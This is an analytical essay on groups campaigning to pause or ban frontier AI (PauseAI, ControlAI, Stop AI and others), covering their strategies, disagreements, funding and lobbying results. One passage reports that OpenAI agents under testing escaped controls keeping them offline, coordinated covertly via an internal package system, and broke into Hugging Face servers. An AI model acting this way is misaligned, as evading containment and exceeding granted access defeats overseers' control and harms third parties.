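# Disagreements over strategy and morality among campaigns to pause or restrain AI development

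## Who is campaigning to slow or stop frontier AI

Since early 2023, a growing number of groups have campaigned to pause, restrict or ban the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of the work of training stronger ones. The campaigners include lobbyists who never hold demonstrations, volunteers who hand out leaflets at tube stations, and a few people who have gone to jail or gone on hunger strike outside a company's offices. Most of them share one fear, but they disagree about what to demand, whom to work with and how far to go.

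### What they fear

The fear is of superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at practically all cognitive tasks. PauseAI, an international network of volunteer groups, does not think that current models threaten humanity's existence, and it expects that most of the next ones won't either. In its *FAQ*, it argues that companies which keep building stronger systems will eventually build one that threatens humanity's existence, and that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make such a system reliably pursue what people want. PauseAI compares the situation to boarding a new aeroplane whose engineers put the chance of a crash at 14%, the mean estimate of a very bad outcome among AI researchers. (The median is 5%, so a minority with high estimates pulls the mean up.) Chris, a 33-year-old on a London march in November 2026, said in an interview carried by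 Yeni Şafak that an AI without human values might extinguish human life "in its quest to attain further power".

Campaigners also fear that the companies cannot stop by themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that started the public campaign, described an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their makers can understand or predict. PauseAI blames market dynamics more than bad character. In its reading, OpenAI takes the danger of extinction seriously but believes a pause is impossible, and so concludes that it had better reach superintelligence first. If every leading company reasons this way, each one trades safety for speed and none feels able to slow down. Campaigners therefore demand that governments step in, preferably all of them together.

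### Pause, ban and the vocabulary of protest

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training more powerful AI systems, with stated conditions for lifting it. A *conditional pause* is a pledge by one developer to stop if the other major developers credibly stop too. A *ban* is a prohibition that either has no planned end or ends only after proof of safety and public consent.

Calls for a pause and calls for a ban overlap more than the groups' names suggest. PauseAI (2024) proposes halting the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. If the alignment problem has no solution, the pause would never end. Such a pause comes close to the prohibition on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2025, which would last until there was broad scientific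 consensus on safety and strong public support. Stop AI, a San Francisco group, wants a permanent ban.

*Direct action* means acting on the target, for instance by blocking a door or interrupting an event, instead of asking a third party such as a parliament to act. It may be legal or illegal. *Civil disobedience* is a narrower term for public, nonviolent and deliberate law-breaking meant to change a law or policy. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) defines it in almost the same way, with human rights change as the aim. A sit-in across a company's entrance is usually both. A hunger strike on the pavement outside is direct action but need not break any law.

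*Nonviolence* means refusing to harm people, but the groups use the word for different rules. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters forbids both physical and verbal aggression, and separately requires them to obey the law. Extinction Rebellion, the climate group, also forbids verbal violence, but its members have long blocked roads, so a group can restrict what protesters say without requiring them to obey the law. Stop AI also calls itself nonviolent. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes how a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference in February 2025 and called the speaker a murderer, which PauseAI's code would have forbidden.

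### How the groups came about

Philosophers and computer scientists such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell had written about the dangers of AI for years before the public campaign began in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit under the MIT professor Max Tegmark, asked all AI labs in a letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the key developers or, failing that, a government moratorium. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, enforced by independent auditors, while policymakers set up regulators, tracked large pools of computing power and made developers liable for harm. The letter is dated 22 March. When Kahn (2023) reported on it a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder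 Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810, but the labs did not stop training.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, put his job on hold in spring 2023 and founded PauseAI in Utrecht that May. Its first public action, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The group then timed protests to international AI summits. It protested at the first one, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and coordinated protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. Maxime Fournes, a mathematician and former deep-learning engineer, now runs the global organisation.

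ControlAI also dates from 2023, and hired a blimp to fly over the Bletchley summit. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup whose chief executive, Connor Leahy, had signed the March letter. It buys advertising and lobbies politicians, but does not organise demonstrations. According to Transformer, ControlAI's most notable achievement is persuading British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on AI's extinction risk.

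In the United States, Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on wild animal welfare, leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation within the PauseAI network that runs its own campaigns. It demonstrates on Capitol Hill and lobbies members of Congress. Two early PauseAI activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law and left to found Stop AI in 2024. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), written by an organiser, announced a sit-in at the company's entrance gate for 21 October of that year. It set out Stop AI's view that a few people repeatedly doing the same at offices and data centres could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the group's term for smarter-than-human AI. The organiser was more modest, writing that a small blockade could annoy OpenAI and draw attention, but that stopping development would take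 many communities acting together. In February 2025, police arrested three members for blocking OpenAI's doors.

That September, Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, living on vitamins and electrolytes. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began his own hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that neither company responded, but the press covered the strikes. Stop AI has since removed both of its founders, and five co-leaders now run it.

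Late in 2025 David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, launched Evitable to "inform and organize the public" about society-wide risks from AI. Around the same time Harry Atkinson, who had worked as a film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a cofounder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain. It launched publicly in January 2026 and differs somewhat from the other campaigns. Pull the Plug's *About Us* does not mention extinction. The group objects to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and wants citizens' assemblies, bodies of ordinary people who hear from experts, to make decisions that bind the British government. Its members interrupt industry events. In October 2026 a small group of them unfurled a banner at a London hotel during a dinner with a senior executive of the chip maker Nvidia, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

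Two other campaigns from 2026 are Stop the AI Race and Ban RSI. Stop the AI Race held a protest in San Francisco in March, which Stop AI joined. Ban RSI opposes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human involvement.

| Group | Founder or leader | Demand | Usual methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (2023) | Joep Meindertsma | Global pause on frontier AI, by treaty | Lawful protest, leaflets, lobbying |
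| ControlAI (2023) | Offshoot of Connor Leahy's Conjecture | Political action on extinction risk | Lobbying, advertising |
| PauseAI US | Holly Elmore | No powerful AI until people can keep it safe | Lawful protest, lobbying Congress |
| Stop AI (2024) | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both since removed | Permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI | Blockades and other civil disobedience |
| Evitable (2025) | David Krueger | Public action on society-wide risks | Informing and organising the public |
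| Pull the Plug (2026) | Harry Atkinson and Frieda Lurken | Binding citizens' assemblies | Marches, disruption of industry events |

Some of the campaigns' money comes from other campaigners or from people in the AI industry. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter that inspired the street movement. In May 2026 the institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) grant page listed $200,000 for Elmore's group. Pull the Plug's organisers say that their backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry. ControlAI has published a long attack on Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the main funder of conventional AI safety work. Transformer's account of the quarrel discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

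### The summer and autumn of 2026

Two events made these small groups grow faster. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, pursuing a task over many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. They got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and coordinated by using an internal software-package system as a message board. Once online, they used exposed login credentials and other weaknesses to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.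 OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended, and told the public on 21 July. It called the episode a "warning shot" but stressed that the test conditions did not resemble its normal products.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and say so more freely in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.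 Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprints both statements. Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low and that the worry is about what recursive self-improvement may produce.

By PauseAI's figures, volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation, when the group called protests in Paris, London and Berlin. Coxon's insider warning brought in far more people than the AI break-in did, although their effects are hard to separate because Coxon cited the break-in as a warning shot and PauseAI was recruiting hard that week. Signing up also takes little effort, but some of the new interest did lead to street protests. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reports that PauseAI UK marched through London with roughly 1,000 people on 21 November, and that Pull the Plug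 followed on 5 December with a march against new data centres. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) describes a protest outside Anthropic in San Francisco on 2 December, where one sign spelled out the initials RSI as "Really Stupid Idea" and 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike.

### Why PauseAI rejects the label "anti-AI"

Newspapers tend to label all of these campaigns "anti-AI". PauseAI objects, partly on grounds of accuracy, and its supporters complained about Transformer's November 2025 guide until the editors added a clarification. PauseAI wants to halt only the largest general-purpose systems, and would leave almost all existing AI legal, along with narrow tools such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. It describes most of its members as techno-optimists. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba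 Rehman, a volunteer who began studying biology in the hope of extending human life and came to believe that AI would end it first. PauseAI's stated values include "Using AI is ok". It uses AI models to translate its website and does not want "purity spirals" in which members compete to shun the technology.

PauseAI also has a tactical reason to deny being anti-AI. One supporter commented under the guide that the people who call the group anti-AI are usually lobbyists for big technology companies, and a group that has to persuade ministers and engineers has reason not to sound hostile to technology. The distinction is sound, but PauseAI's own proposal weakens it a little. The October 2024 version sets the limit at GPT-4, and companies have since trained many ordinary commercial models that are stronger. Read literally, the proposal would now forbid training the successors of products in everyday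 use. Pull the Plug also denies being anti-AI, but on the grounds that it wants the public to decide what AI is for, and the public might decide to have plenty of it.

### What they disagree about

The disputes among these groups concern both what works and what is right:

- Which route could actually produce a halt. PauseAI bets on a lawful mass movement, ControlAI on legislators, Stop AI on nonviolent law-breaking.
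- What to demand: a conditional pause that companies could pledge now, a treaty, or a permanent ban.
- Whether to campaign on extinction alone or to join forces with people who are angry about jobs, data centres and the power of large companies.
- Whether people who work at AI companies are allies or wrongdoers. Coxon helped to train frontier models for three years before warning against them.
- When, if ever, the danger justifies breaking the law.
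- Who answers for violence. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman; PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned it, and critics blamed the rhetoric of extinction anyway.
- What earlier movements and the research on disruptive protest teach. Fournes calls the tactics of the road-blocking climate protesters "extremely counterproductive", while some of those protesters now work for Pull the Plug.
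- How a campaign can tell whether it is getting anywhere, when the companies have not stopped and sign-ups are easy to count.

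## The case for a lawful mass movement

In mid-2026, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes made PauseAI's case at length in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They were raising money, so the essay is partly a pitch. Near the start, they imagine a policy expert from ControlAI briefing a member of the European Parliament on the danger of catastrophe from frontier AI. The briefing is good, and the politician more or less believes it, but she does nothing. Acting would mean opposing an industry her own government is courting and getting ahead of colleagues who would rather wait. She tells herself that if it really mattered, voters would be writing to her about it.

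Da Rui and Fournes made the story up, but they based it on a real event. In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with its position. Da Rui and Fournes give two accounts of the rest. In one, an MEP told them that she could not act without public support, while in the other, Bricmont asked for more of it. The second account is much weaker evidence, because politicians often ask campaigners for more support.

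On this account, politicians lack a *constituency*, a body of voters organised enough for them to see, count and fear losing. PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, an earlier statement on its website of the steps by which its campaigning is supposed to get results, instead attributes the core problem to politicians' lack of information and emotional insight. If information were the whole problem, more briefings would solve it. Fournes, who once worked in quantitative finance, compares the politician to a fund manager, who keeps clients after losing money along with everyone else but not after losing it alone. Warning of extinction carries a similar risk until enough serious people do it openly.

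When an Australian volunteer who commented on the essay first met with a politician's office, a staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, although in surveys about four fifths of people were worried about its effects.

Sceptics reply that public opinion has little influence over a decision like this. A commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, pointed to the US government's ban on Fable, an Anthropic model, which had no visible public constituency behind it. Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without one, but argued more narrowly that a lasting international pause needs steady pressure from somewhere. Such a pause would go against both a rich industry and governments' wish to be ahead, and a new executive can undo a predecessor's decision overnight.

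The narrower claim is the better one, though Da Rui and Fournes admit that countries agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. They answer that far more money and power are at stake this time. That is plausible, but the need for a movement then depends on an estimate of the opposition's size, which could be too high or too low.

### Five conditions for a pause

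Da Rui and Fournes think an international pause requires:

1. a public mandate visible enough that signing a treaty rewards leaders politically;
2. enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position;
3. enough political will in several major-power governments to make staying out unattractive;
4. a technical and governance framework that is ready to use;
5. the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

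They claim that PauseAI can supply the public mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond to events. Experts and policy organisations would have to persuade elites and draft the framework.

The emphasis on events comes from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who use "moment of the whirlwind" to mean a sudden surge of mass participation that briefly makes goals achievable that had seemed impossible. Only a movement that already exists can use such a moment. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a small test of this. PauseAI held protests in three capitals that week, so it can evidently react to events, but it is still unknown whether it can turn a reaction into policy.

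The claim about political will in the major powers is the weakest of the three. In mid-2026 PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, and PauseAI US runs separately. One commenter thought the group's strategy was close to the best available but gave this as the main reason for not donating. The commenter guessed that a treaty is three times as likely to go through if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones. Australian volunteers answered that non-aligned countries such as Indonesia and Singapore could offer the United States and China terms that neither would have to treat as surrender. PauseAI also notes that small groups of countries often start treaties, and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and CFCs. A treaty might begin elsewhere in these ways, but the United States and China would still have to sign it.

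The website gives a better answer, which the essay leaves out. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train large models, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would stop. A European movement could more plausibly influence the Dutch government than the White House.

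### Why a group that marches calls itself a change agent

Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme by Bill Moyer, an American activist who died in 2002, to describe their place among the campaigns. According to Waging Nonviolence's *What role were you born to play in social change?* (2016), Moyer was a significant leader in the US anti-nuclear movement and was best known for a model of the eight stages of successful movements. In *The Four Roles of Social Activism*, he argued that a movement needs people in four roles, and that each can be played well or badly.

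| Role | What it does, according to Moyer | Who fills it, according to da Rui and Fournes |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen | Stands for values most people share, and so wins the movement respect | The concerned public, science communicators, experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell |
| Reformer | Works through legislatures, courts and lobbying to turn goals into law | ControlAI and MIRI, a research institute that drafts treaty texts |
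| Rebel | Says a loud "No!" through demonstrations, marches and civil disobedience | Groups that build on general anti-AI feeling |
| Change agent | Educates and organises the majority over the long term | PauseAI |

Marches are listed in the rebel's row, and da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to put PauseAI there. They reply that their protests are meant to show how large and serious the constituency is, and are not hostile to the established order. They also have a tactical concern. Parts of the industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants, and ordinary people would find it harder to admit they are worried if the public saw PauseAI as rebels.

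Moyer's text allows this. It lets organisations choose their roles and lists rallies among the reformer's tools as well, so a group's tactics do not settle which role it is playing. But Moyer also lists "Tunnel vision: advocates single issue" among the ways to be a bad change agent, and PauseAI deliberately has a single issue. Da Rui and Fournes call the scheme a practitioner's heuristic, and it can't be relied on for much more than that.

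### What a politician can count

Advocates of a lawful mass movement draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly for a test of whether politicians will take notice. *Social Movements, 1768-2004* (Tilly, 2004) traces the social movement to the later eighteenth century, when people in Western Europe and North America began to make organised public claims in a new way. Movements back their demands with displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, which *What is a social movement?* (Levine) describes as assets that command attention. Roughly, this means that many respectable-looking people want the same thing and will put up with some trouble to get it.

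Da Rui and Fournes divide the work between the mass of supporters, who show numbers, consistency and commitment, and practised volunteers, who meet politicians face to face and show worthiness. Clumsy letters therefore do little harm, because they only have to show that voters care, while the practised volunteers make the argument. Unity means agreeing on the demand, whether a member is worried about extinction, hacking or democracy. PauseAI's *Values* calls this "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires".

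Commitment is harder to reconcile with the group's methods. By the essay's reasoning, a politician is impressed that voters took the time to find out whom to write to and what to say. Yet PauseAI has built a tool, Activoice, that lets a supporter send a personalised email in under a minute. The tool will increase the number of emails but make each one weaker evidence of commitment.

Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, has a plan that would show more commitment. Miller's *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) describes two scenarios, one of which has 10,000 dedicated volunteers working like the American sugar lobby. Twenty people in each constituency would write to their MP, ask for a meeting and all attend it. (The UK has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers.) When Miller wrote, about twenty people were giving more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes, and perhaps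 a hundred would attend events fairly reliably.

### Organisers who train organisers, and the objection from time

To grow from a hundred people to thousands, PauseAI relies on what da Rui and Fournes call recursive organising. A chapter leader's main job is to teach other people to do the work and to help the best of them lead in turn, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, then travels to the city and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call, and the national chapter checks that the group could survive losing its leader.

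PauseAI has decent evidence for working through personal contact. The sociologist Doug McAdam studied people who applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in 1964. Practically all the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having ties to other participants and earlier experience of organising. Damon Centola's work on how behaviour spreads similarly found that people take up a demanding or controversial position after hearing about it from several people they trust, while one exposure can be enough for something easy. So PauseAI has reason to think that advertising alone won't produce committed members.

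But trust takes time, and the people most afraid of superintelligence tend to think there are only a few years left. In Miller's other scenario, a million people march on Westminster after an AI catastrophe that stops short of extinction, and the prime minister is forced to open negotiations. A commenter roughly estimated the chance of this at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep doubling every seven months, a 10% chance of a suitable catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government gives way. Miller objected that a government would be fairly likely to respond once the catastrophe had happened, and put the chance of the catastrophe nearer 30%. If "fairly likely" means 50%, the total rises to 7.5%, though all of these inputs are little better than guesses.

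If attendance had doubled every seven months from 300 in February, the march on 21 November 2026 would have drawn a little over 700 people. ETV Bharat put the crowd at roughly 1,000. Doubling every seven months, it would take nearly six more years to reach a million. Miller does not expect steady growth to be enough. In his model, each person becomes concerned after seeing a certain amount of evidence, and better AI pushes more people past that threshold. He gave PauseAI UK a 20% chance of having 10,000 people volunteer at least five hours a month before AI transforms society, or about 50% if it had ten staff.

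*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) replies more bluntly that if there is no time for a movement, there is no time for research or policy work either. This doesn't follow, since a few officials can act in days, as they did over Fable. The essay's better argument is that even pessimistic forecasts leave a good chance of superintelligence arriving later, which justifies putting some resources into a movement in case there is time. The objection that time is too short does hold against anyone who expects ordinary growth to win a pause within two or three years, but it is weaker against building an organisation now, while nobody knows when the next shock will come.

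### Keeping a fast-growing movement on course

PauseAI is a federation. Under the charter that PauseAI (2026) published in March, informal local groups need approval before they can use the organisation's resources. Above them are chapters, which have a core team and a record of sustained campaigns. Each chapter adopts the same mission, values, public positions and code of conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke. When the essay appeared, the global organisation was still working to bring the chapters' web domains and social media accounts under its control. PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* sets penalties for individual members, from a quiet reminder to a permanent ban.

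Da Rui and Fournes designed much of this with particular failures in mind, and published a table of them.

| Failure | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| "West pauses, China wins": the campaign looks one-sided and feeds the race | Others quote PauseAI's material to justify racing | Ask only for a binding international treaty; build a presence in Asia; show that the public in key countries prefers coordination |
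| A Luddite reputation | Press coverage, or supporters themselves, use anti-technology terms | A positive message that offers solutions; distance from general anti-AI feeling |
| Capture or drift | Chapters depart from the core values; outsiders join in order to steer them | Charter, revocable licence, code of conduct, approved materials |
| Association with violence | A faction in or near PauseAI advocates or uses violence | Strict nonviolence; public dissociation; no alliance with such groups |
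| Crowding out better work | PauseAI's money comes from the same pool as other valuable projects | Find new donors; consult trusted advisers; shrink, merge or hand work over if need be |

They rate every failure as reversible, except that an association with violence would be catastrophic if PauseAI reacted too slowly. Some of the safeguards were still only plans. The planned presence in Asia did not yet exist, and a group struggling to fund itself would not find it easy to shrink for the sake of others.

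Drift is the failure critics raise most, and the licence has an obvious gap because it does not cover PauseAI US, which has the name but is outside the federation. Later in 2026, the global organisation publicly withdrew its endorsement of the American leadership over attacks on people's character, as *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records, but it had no licence to revoke.

A licence also cannot control why people join. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of new members care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, and said that the chapter keeps bringing politicians and journalists back to extinction. The February 2026 march in London seems to have focused on extinction less consistently. One attendee complained that PauseAI's own speaker never mentioned it. The attendee also disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that people worried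 about present harms had come to support a pause "of their own accord" at the closing assembly. According to the attendee, each table listed its concerns, nobody changed their mind, and the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand.

Other critics fear co-option, in which companies with better lobbyists might steer the political will a movement creates into rules that entrench them. PauseAI answers that a precise demand is hard to swap for another, and that it is trying not to build a movement like Occupy Wall Street, which had no clear demand. People inside the movement seem to be watching for co-option. In one small case, a volunteer proposed ethical investment guidelines for AI, and a chapter representative with a background in climate campaigning warned within minutes that companies could use them as they had used greenwashing.

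The commenter from CeSIA had the strongest reply to both worries, which was that a public movement about AI is coming anyway, whether over jobs, copyright or something else, and it is better if one of the groups in it concentrates on catastrophe. That holds as long as PauseAI keeps that focus, and the London complaint is a reason to keep checking that it does.

### Why PauseAI obeys the law

PauseAI gives both moral and strategic reasons for its restraint. After the attacks on Sam Altman's home, it called violence morally wrong. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, it explained that it rejects personal attacks because they are unethical, not because they are unhelpful. Its *Protesters Code of Conduct* gives the strategic reason, calling violence "the quickest way to undermine our message".

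Neither reason rules out a peaceful sit-in, which is illegal but need not hurt or insult anyone. PauseAI has a moral argument that comes closer to ruling one out. The group objects to a handful of companies deciding humanity's future without asking, and wants to respond by democratic means. But many democrats have considered sit-ins compatible with democracy, so the case for strict legality has to be mostly strategic.

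The case for a lawful mass movement depends on worthiness. Many of PauseAI UK's members had never campaigned for anything before, and Miller thinks this makes the group attractive to a "silent majority" that is not very political. Such people may stay away if they could be arrested for taking part, and an MP risks little by being seen with them. The failure table reflects the same assumption, listing "violent or illegal factions" as a single threat to the movement's legitimacy.

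The policy dates from the group's early days, though not everyone was sure of it. ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024) reports that members debated whether sit-ins would be too disruptive. One thought they probably wouldn't be, saying "We do what we have to, in the end". A leader wanted PauseAI to be the "moderate base" for other organisations, and another did not feel suited to leading a movement that wasn't completely legal.

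Staying within the law makes it harder for a movement to show commitment, one of the criteria in Tilly's test, because someone who goes to jail for a cause displays more commitment than someone who spends an afternoon at a legal protest. PauseAI accepts this in exchange for worthiness and, it hopes, numbers. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the public reacts to disruption, which researchers have studied.

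### The charge of copying the climate movement

Some critics in AI safety circles think PauseAI imitates climate campaigners without the scientific consensus that made their protests credible. They argue that AI researchers do not agree about extinction the way climate scientists agree about warming, so blockading an AI company is like holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century, before climate scientists had reached that agreement.

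The comparison is wrong about tactics, because PauseAI doesn't do blockades and Fournes has publicly rejected the road-blocking style. A PauseAI organiser addressed the comparison in *What is the risk level above which you'd be OK with pausing*, arguing that AI is the easier problem because people can grasp that it is dangerous to create something smarter than themselves, the remedy is in the group's name, and nobody has to make big sacrifices. The last point now looks weaker, since Da Rui and Fournes themselves warn that governments are building AI into public services and defence, and that parties are starting to count on economic windfalls from it.

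The organiser's other models included the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the campaign against the American XL Bully, a dog that Britain has banned. The abolitionists and suffragettes were fighting wrongs that anyone could see, so they did not have to defend a forecast. The dog ban is a closer parallel because it targeted something dangerous, but it came after fatal attacks.

PauseAI says its views "echo scientific consensus". It cites Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades and Russell's warning that we are on course to lose control. It also says that 86% of AI researchers consider the control problem real and important. A warning from a United Nations panel of scientists, reported by Yeni Şafak, is closer to an official scientific judgement. The panel warned that AI's abilities are growing too fast for today's safeguards.

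The critics are right that this falls short of the climate consensus. Researchers can agree that a problem is important without expecting catastrophe or wanting a pause, and climate scientists can measure warming that has already happened. But that doesn't make protest premature, because PauseAI wants companies to wait until somebody knows how to build these systems safely, and to justify waiting it only has to show that the danger is too large to ignore. In the survey behind its aeroplane comparison, the median estimate of the chance of a very bad outcome was 5%, so about half of the researchers put it at least that high.

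## The case for working through legislators and companies

PauseAI expects even well-briefed politicians to do nothing until voters press them. ControlAI, which had fewer than fifteen staff in early 2026, has spent two years briefing politicians anyway, because it thinks most of them have never heard that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Other advocates of restraint also avoid street protests. Some collect signatures from eminent people, and others have tried to write a pause into AI companies' own rules.

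### From a briefing to a law

On paper, ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps: design policies against superintelligence, then inform everyone with a part in the democratic process and ask each of them to take a position. In practice there are more:

1. Staff write to legislators they have never met and ask for a meeting.
2. At the meeting they explain the extinction risk bluntly and ask the legislator to sign a short public statement.
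3. Signers speak out, call debates, and table amendments and bills.
4. Their country bans the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibits precursors such as automated AI research, and licenses advanced AI development.
5. Countries with such laws form a coalition and negotiate a treaty, backed by the inspections and sanctions that governments already use against nuclear proliferation.

ControlAI ran its pilot in Britain, starting in December 2024 with no contacts in parliament. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped found, and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the total at "more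 than 125" at the end of July, so sign-ups had probably slowed.

About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it later signed. ControlAI held just over 160 meetings, so that rate accounts for at most about 80 signatures. The rest presumably came by email or from people who already agreed.

Abroad, ControlAI is at an earlier stage. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in all.

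| Country | Briefings | Results |
|---|---|---|
| UK | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | 125 signers, two House of Lords debates |
| Canada | 100 lawmakers in about nine months, all by one employee | Signers from several parties, parliamentary hearings |
| United States | 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices | A draft bill in circulation among both parties |
| Germany | One employee | A public statement |

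One MP signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The German version still includes a call for Canada to negotiate, evidently left over from copying.

ControlAI collected 125 signatures in sixteen months. lgonza compares it with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, needed about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. But the comparison counts peers and members of devolved legislatures along with MPs. Only about half of ControlAI's Westminster signers sit in the Commons, so it gained roughly 35 MPs a year, the same rate as Zero Hour. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, won over 87 MPs in one year. However, ControlAI had a much stranger message and only about three people promoting it.

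### How far the signatures reach

British signers commit to less than ControlAI wants. Those who sign its *Campaign Statement* for the UK agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised, but they do not ask for a ban. Labour MPs who sign are therefore asking their own party's government to keep a promise. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in parliament, told Ahmed that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI industry.

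ControlAI had already written a draft bill with a parliamentary lawyer, and on 8 September 2026 one of its supporters, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The call for an outright ban drew about three quarters as many MPs and peers as the milder statement had, which suggests that many who signed the statement meant it.

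The government said the bill was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave this bill little chance of getting much past its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. The government also rejected the idea of a "kill switch", which Sobel proposed in an amendment that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

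ControlAI mostly reaches backbenchers and peers, while AI companies talk to ministers. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its allies, and roughly one with ControlAI. Even a hundred sympathetic backbenchers can't pass a law over the government's objection, though they can embarrass it.

ControlAI's campaign may still have moved the government a little. In November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed the statement, would lead the debate. On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point and promised to use Britain's G20 year to seek a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The signers of the September letter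 had also asked him to use the G20, though they wanted a ban. Nobody can say how much ControlAI contributed to the change. Burnham cited the government's AI Security Institute and the approach of recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face break-in had frightened people who had no contact with lobbyists.

ControlAI probably helps its case by regularly calling superintelligence a security threat. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments accept economic costs more readily for security than in ordinary technology policy.

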